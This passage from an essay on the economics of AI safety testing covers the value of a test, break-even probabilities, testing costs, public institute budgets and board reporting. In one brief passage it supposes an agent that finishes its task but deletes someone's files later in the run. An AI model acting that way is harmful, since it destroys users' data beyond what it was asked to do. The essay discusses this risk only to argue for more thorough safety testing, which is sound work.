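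That assumes nothing else would limit the harm. Suppose filters, monitoring and a gradual launch would stop 60% of it anyway, so that an undetected flaw does $80 million of harm. The expected loss is then $8 million without the test and $4.1 million with it, so the test is worth about $3.9 million. Its value falls by 68%, more than the 60% fall in harm, because each alarm costs as much as before. If the test costs $2 million, the net gain is $1.9 million.

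The committee also has to compare the test with what the company would actually do without it. In the first version of the example, releasing the model has an expected cost of $20 million, while delaying it costs $15 million. If engineers could find and repair the flaw during a delay without the test, the company would do better to delay every model. Compared with that policy, the test saves $7.3 million instead of $12.3 million. All of that saving comes from clean results, which allow the company to launch 88.5% of its models on time. With the other checks in place, releasing costs $8 million on average, which is less than delaying, so the company would release without the test and the saving is still $3.9 million.

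The repair matters as well. If it removes only 80% of the harm, the value drops from $3.9 million to about $2.8 million.

### What happens if managers ignore the result

If managers release the model despite an alarm, the test is worth nothing and the company has wasted the $2 million it paid. If they act on half of the alarms but can't tell true ones from false ones, the test is worth half its full value, or about $1.9 million, slightly less than its price.

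Ignoring an alarm would lose money on average in this example. An alarm goes off for 11.5% of models, and 7.0% of models both set one off and have the flaw, so an alarm means a 61% chance that the flaw is real. Releasing the model anyway would save $15 million but risk an average loss of $49 million. Managers under pressure to launch may still do it, and the company's record of failed tests shows how often they have. If, of the last 20 models that failed a test, they released 3 without fixing the failure, the committee can reduce its estimate of the next test's value by 15%.

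Before paying for a test, the committee can ask the person responsible for the release to write down which result would delay the launch. If no result would, the money is better spent elsewhere.

### The break-even probability

The 10% chance of a flaw is usually the least certain number in the calculation. A committee can instead work out how likely a flaw would have to be for the test to pay for itself. The value of the test, after its price, is:

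value = p × d × L − [p × d + (1 − p) × a] × C − T

- p is the chance that the model has the flaw.
- d is the detection rate.
- L is the harm an undetected flaw would do after the other checks have done their work.
- a is the false alarm rate on sound models.
- C is the cost of an alarm.
- T is the price of the test.

Setting the value to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p = (a × C + T) / [d × (L − C) + a × C]

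With the other checks in place, the test is worth buying if the chance of a flaw is higher than (0.75 + 2) / (0.7 × 65 + 0.75), or about 5.9%, with amounts in millions of dollars. Even a free test would be worth running only if the chance were higher than 1.6%, because false alarms cost money.

The company can compare 5.9% with its own history. If 4 of its last 40 releases had a serious flaw, the best estimate is 10%, but with so few releases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The test would lose money at the bottom of that range. The company could reasonably use the test on models that differ a lot from their predecessors, where flaws are more likely, and skip it for small updates.

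### The second test is worth less

Suppose the company considers running a second, equally good test on every model that passes the first. Only about 3.4% of those models still have the flaw. If the two tests miss different things, the second is worth about $0.7 million, compared with $3.9 million for the first. If each test costs $2 million, the company should buy only the first.

Two tests often miss the same flaws. If the second finds only 35% of the flaws the first missed, its value falls to about $40,000. If it finds 90% of them, its value rises to $1.1 million, so a test quite different from the first could be worth buying for $500,000.

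The failures that last year's tests missed are better evidence for deciding what to buy next than the ones they caught. A new test adds something if it would have caught the missed failures, but it mostly repeats work the company has already paid for if it would only find the others again.

### What testing costs

Computing is the best-documented cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, or less than $2 each. Its organisers later added more agents, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the new total at about $46,000 for 242 runs, an average of $190 each.

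Evaluations cost much more with the strongest models and the longest tasks. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build interactive simulations from videos, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each cost about $14 per task, while the cheapest class of models averaged less than $2. Running either Claude model once on all 222 tasks would cost about $3,100. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of an expensive model over a single software benchmark costs more than $2,200, and that development can take dozens of passes. Thirty passes would cost more than $66,000.

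Safety tests can involve many more tasks than a benchmark. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. At $2 to $14 a task, an outside customer would pay roughly $110,000 to $760,000 to run that many. A developer pays less than the list price to run its own model, but it can't use those computers for other work in the meantime.

The cost of a test is a poor guide to its thoroughness. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. Much of the difference came from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The test cost about $1,000, of which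 only $25 went on building the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed similar tests of agents on long, realistic tasks. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and had no clear relationship to task difficulty. One of the most expensive tests, at about $20,000, was Anthropic's experiment in building a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Experts also need a lot of time to judge the results, and a computing bill doesn't include their salaries. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish their costs.

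*EarlyEval* describes a method for making testing cheaper, which predicts during a run whether the agent will succeed and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This suits tests of ability, but safety teams should be more careful with it, because an agent that is clearly going to finish its task may still delete someone's files later in the run, and a run stopped early would not show it. A team could plant faults late in tasks to measure how many failures early stopping would miss.

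Much less is public about the price of expert red teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed that FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, but not what it paid, if anything. A committee can make a rough estimate from working hours. The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game spent 160 person-hours on the first round, which would cost $32,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. That leaves out recruitment, secure access, and the time the developer's staff spend answering testers' questions and reproducing their findings.

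Outside evaluators' fees are also hard to find, and a fee can understate the cost if a foundation or a government pays the evaluator's staff. For most companies, the best source of cost data will be their own invoices and timesheets.

On these figures, delay can easily cost more than testing. At $300,000 a day, a one-week delay costs $2.1 million, enough for more than 900 benchmark passes at $2,200 each. A company that wants to spend less on evaluation might save more by starting tests earlier, so that fewer alarms delay a launch, than by running fewer tests.

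### What governments spend

Britain has the larger public budget for testing advanced models. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. DSIT says these figures are a guide and its final spending may differ. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute (about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Treasury lists the purposes as testing, research and technical standards but does not say how many years the money covers. If spread over three years, it would raise the planned budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

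Dividing that budget by the number of models tested would not give the cost of a test, because the institute (AISI) also advises policymakers, does its own research and has awarded more than £15 million in grants.

The American testing centre has about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Congress's agreement for the 2026 fiscal year, quoted by the federal spending tracker Federal Budget IQ, provides at least $55 million for AI work at the centre's parent institute and caps the centre's share at $10 million.

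The bill that a House committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal and acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate bill. On 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its version of the spending bill.

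Legislators choosing between $20 million and $100 million need to know what each would buy. The centre could list the models it would test with $20 million, the kinds of danger it couldn't test for, and how many of those it could cover with $50 million and with $100 million. It could also estimate how many of the added tests would repeat the developers' own. Legislators can't learn this from the comparison with Britain, since the British institute might be spending too much or too little.

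### When nobody can measure the probability

The worked example depends on a company having some idea of how often its models are seriously flawed, but there is no record to draw on for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus. It describes, but does not try to solve, problems at every stage of managing the risks, including how to estimate the likelihood of harm and how to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

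A budget still has to contain a number. There are three common ways of choosing one without a reliable probability.

The break-even formula gives the chance of a flaw above which a test is worth buying. Suppose a flaw could lead to $10 billion of harm, other checks would stop 60% of it, and a $2 million test would find half of such flaws. With the same alarm costs as before, the test pays for itself if the chance of the flaw is above about one in 700. A board member who puts the chance at one in 100 and another who puts it at one in 500 can then agree to buy the test without settling their disagreement. A ministry can use a simpler calculation: a testing institute that costs £60 million a year covers its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a £6 billion disaster by one percentage point.

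Break-even analysis doesn't help if the board's estimates run from one in 100 to one in a million. People also have little intuition for the difference between one in 700 and one in 7,000. The break-even chance also depends on the detection rate, which nobody has measured on real catastrophic flaws. If the test finds 5% of them instead of half, the break-even chance rises to about one in 70. A team can also make almost any test look worthwhile by imagining a bigger disaster. At $100 billion of harm, the same $2 million test would break even at a chance of about one in 7,000.

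The method is more reliable for choosing between tests for the same danger, because the probability and size of the disaster affect both tests equally. Suppose one test costs $1 million and finds 30% of planted faults, and another costs $3 million and finds 60%, including everything the first finds. The first $1 million adds 30 percentage points of detection, and the next $2 million adds another 30. A board can make this comparison even if it has no idea how likely the disaster is, but the comparison doesn't determine how much to spend in total.

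A company can also set a fixed minimum, such as a percentage of each model's training cost. The argument for a minimum comes from Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, in which managers under pressure for output cut prevention first. A minimum that managers can't waive protects testing from that pressure, and the company can set it without first agreeing on a probability.

Spending measures effort, not protection. A company could meet the target with an inefficient scaffold, or with an agent that spends $975 waiting for Apple. It could also relabel ordinary quality checks as safety tests. If training becomes cheaper, a fixed percentage buys less testing for a model that may be just as dangerous. Managers may also treat the minimum as the right amount and refuse to spend more.

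It would make more sense to base the minimum on what the testing achieves. A company could require that every major model be tested for each catastrophic danger on a fixed list, that each test find at least 70% of recently planted faults, and that someone outside the company plant them. The budget would then be whatever it costs to meet these requirements, and it would fall if testers became more efficient. The 70% threshold would still be a judgement, but the board could at least see what testing its money buys.

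The argument for a legal duty is that much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Suppose the company in the worked example would bear only 20% of the $80 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. After an alarm, its expected loss from releasing the model is about $9.7 million, which is less than the $15 million cost of delay. A company that considered only its own finances would release the model anyway, so the test would be worth nothing to it, even though the test is worth $3.9 million to society as a whole. A legal duty can close that gap, which better accounting can't do, and it also protects a careful company from losing business to a careless one during the delay.

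The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities imposes no such duty, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. For cars, by contrast, a US federal agency runs crash tests into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to ABC News.

One objection to a legal duty is that AI tests go out of date much faster than crash tests, so a law that names particular tests may soon require useless ones. A law that only demands "adequate" evaluation lets developers decide what is adequate unless a regulator has enough staff to challenge them, and $10 million a year would hardly pay for that staff. Compliance costs are also a bigger burden for small developers than for large ones, though a law can exempt models below a certain capability. Someone also still has to decide how much testing the law should require, and they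 have no better estimate of the probability than the board had.

None of the three methods is enough alone, but each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For catastrophic dangers, I would start with a minimum defined by detection, because only this method specifies what the tests must be able to do. Break-even analysis can then identify any requirement that would be justified only if disaster were implausibly likely. The law should set the minimum where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, because the company has too little reason to set it itself. Ordinary failures such as wrong bookings happen often enough to measure, so the value-of-information calculation can determine how much to spend on testing for them.

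### A one-page report for a board

A board needs enough information to question the testing budget, and that information should fit on one page. This sample page covers a year of releases at the travel company whose assistant booked tickets for the wrong date. All the figures are invented.

| Item | This year |
|---|---|
| Catches | 14 serious faults in 12 releases, counted by root cause |
| Escapes | 5 serious faults discovered within 90 days of release; they cost $600,000 |
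| Share found before release | 15 of 20 (75%), including 1 fault that we knew about and released |
| Detection rate on planted faults | 13 of 20 (65%; plausible range 41% to 85%), with 1 false alarm on 20 clean copies |
| Adjusted value of catches | $1.9 million (range $0.7 million to $5 million); headline value $5.2 million |
| Not priced | Missed weddings, funerals and medical appointments; customers who would have left |
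| Decisions changed | 2 launches delayed, 1 feature withdrawn, 11 faults fixed without delay; 1 launch went ahead despite a failed test, approved by the head of product |
| Costs and delays | $700,000 for all testing, including tests that found nothing; 9 days of delay, at $180,000 |
| What the next $150,000 would buy | An outside test of every release; expected saving $270,000 (range $90,000 to $430,000) |

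On the central estimate, catching these failures was worth about $1 million more than the testing and delays cost. At the bottom of the range, the company had a net loss of $180,000. A board that sees both figures can tell that the programme probably paid for itself but may have lost money.

The last line matters most for the budget, and its calculation belongs in a note underneath. In a trial, the proposed test found 4 of the 7 planted faults that the current tests had missed. Past fixes removed 80% of the harm on average. If the test does as well on real faults, and next year's escapes would otherwise cost as much as this year's, the expected saving is:

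4/7 × 0.8 × $600,000 ≈ $270,000

The formula doesn't discount for other checks because the escapes had got past all of them. The range reflects only the uncertainty from having few planted faults, so the true uncertainty is wider. At the low end, the test would cost more than it saves. The board could pay for the test on the next six releases, then decide again once it has more evidence of how many new faults the test finds.

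The line about decisions is the most tempting to leave out because it shows when managers overruled the testers, but it is also the best check on whether more testing would change the company's decisions. If the company had released five models despite failed tests, the board would have good reason to address that before paying for more tests. A cancelled launch, such as that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, also belongs on this line, with the reason and the test that prompted it.

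### Reports for funders and ministries

A foundation that pays for outside testing needs different information, because it doesn't control the release and receives none of the savings. A ministry answers to the public and may be paying for several kinds of work at once.

| Item | For a foundation | For a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Faults that the developer's own tests had missed | Results of the same test on every company's models |
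| Value | Harm avoided by everyone, including users | The same, with expected deaths on a separate line |
| Credit | The chance that nobody else would have paid for the work | The chance that developers would have done the test without the government |
| Decisions changed | What the developer did, with evidence from the developer | Releases delayed, warnings issued and rules changed |
| Costs | The grant, other funders' money and free help from developers | Testing, research, grants and policy advice separately; delays to companies and their customers |
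| Next sum | Tests that would not happen without the grant | What the institute would do at two or three budget levels |

The line on credit can change a foundation's decision. Suppose a $500,000 grant pays for tests whose catches have an adjusted value of $1.2 million. If there is a 70% chance that the developer would have paid for the same tests itself, the grant added only $360,000 of expected value. The foundation might do more good by funding a tester that examines a danger no developer will pay to investigate. It might still prefer the first grant if it wants the tester to be independent, since a tester that depends on a developer's fees may be slower to criticise that developer. In that case, the report should give independence as the reason for the grant.

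A ministry also has to deal with secrecy. An institute can put whatever it can't publish in a confidential annex for the legislators who oversee its budget. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why the American centre had stopped publishing its results. Without public results or an annex, legislators can't judge whether doubling the centre's budget would double what it finds.
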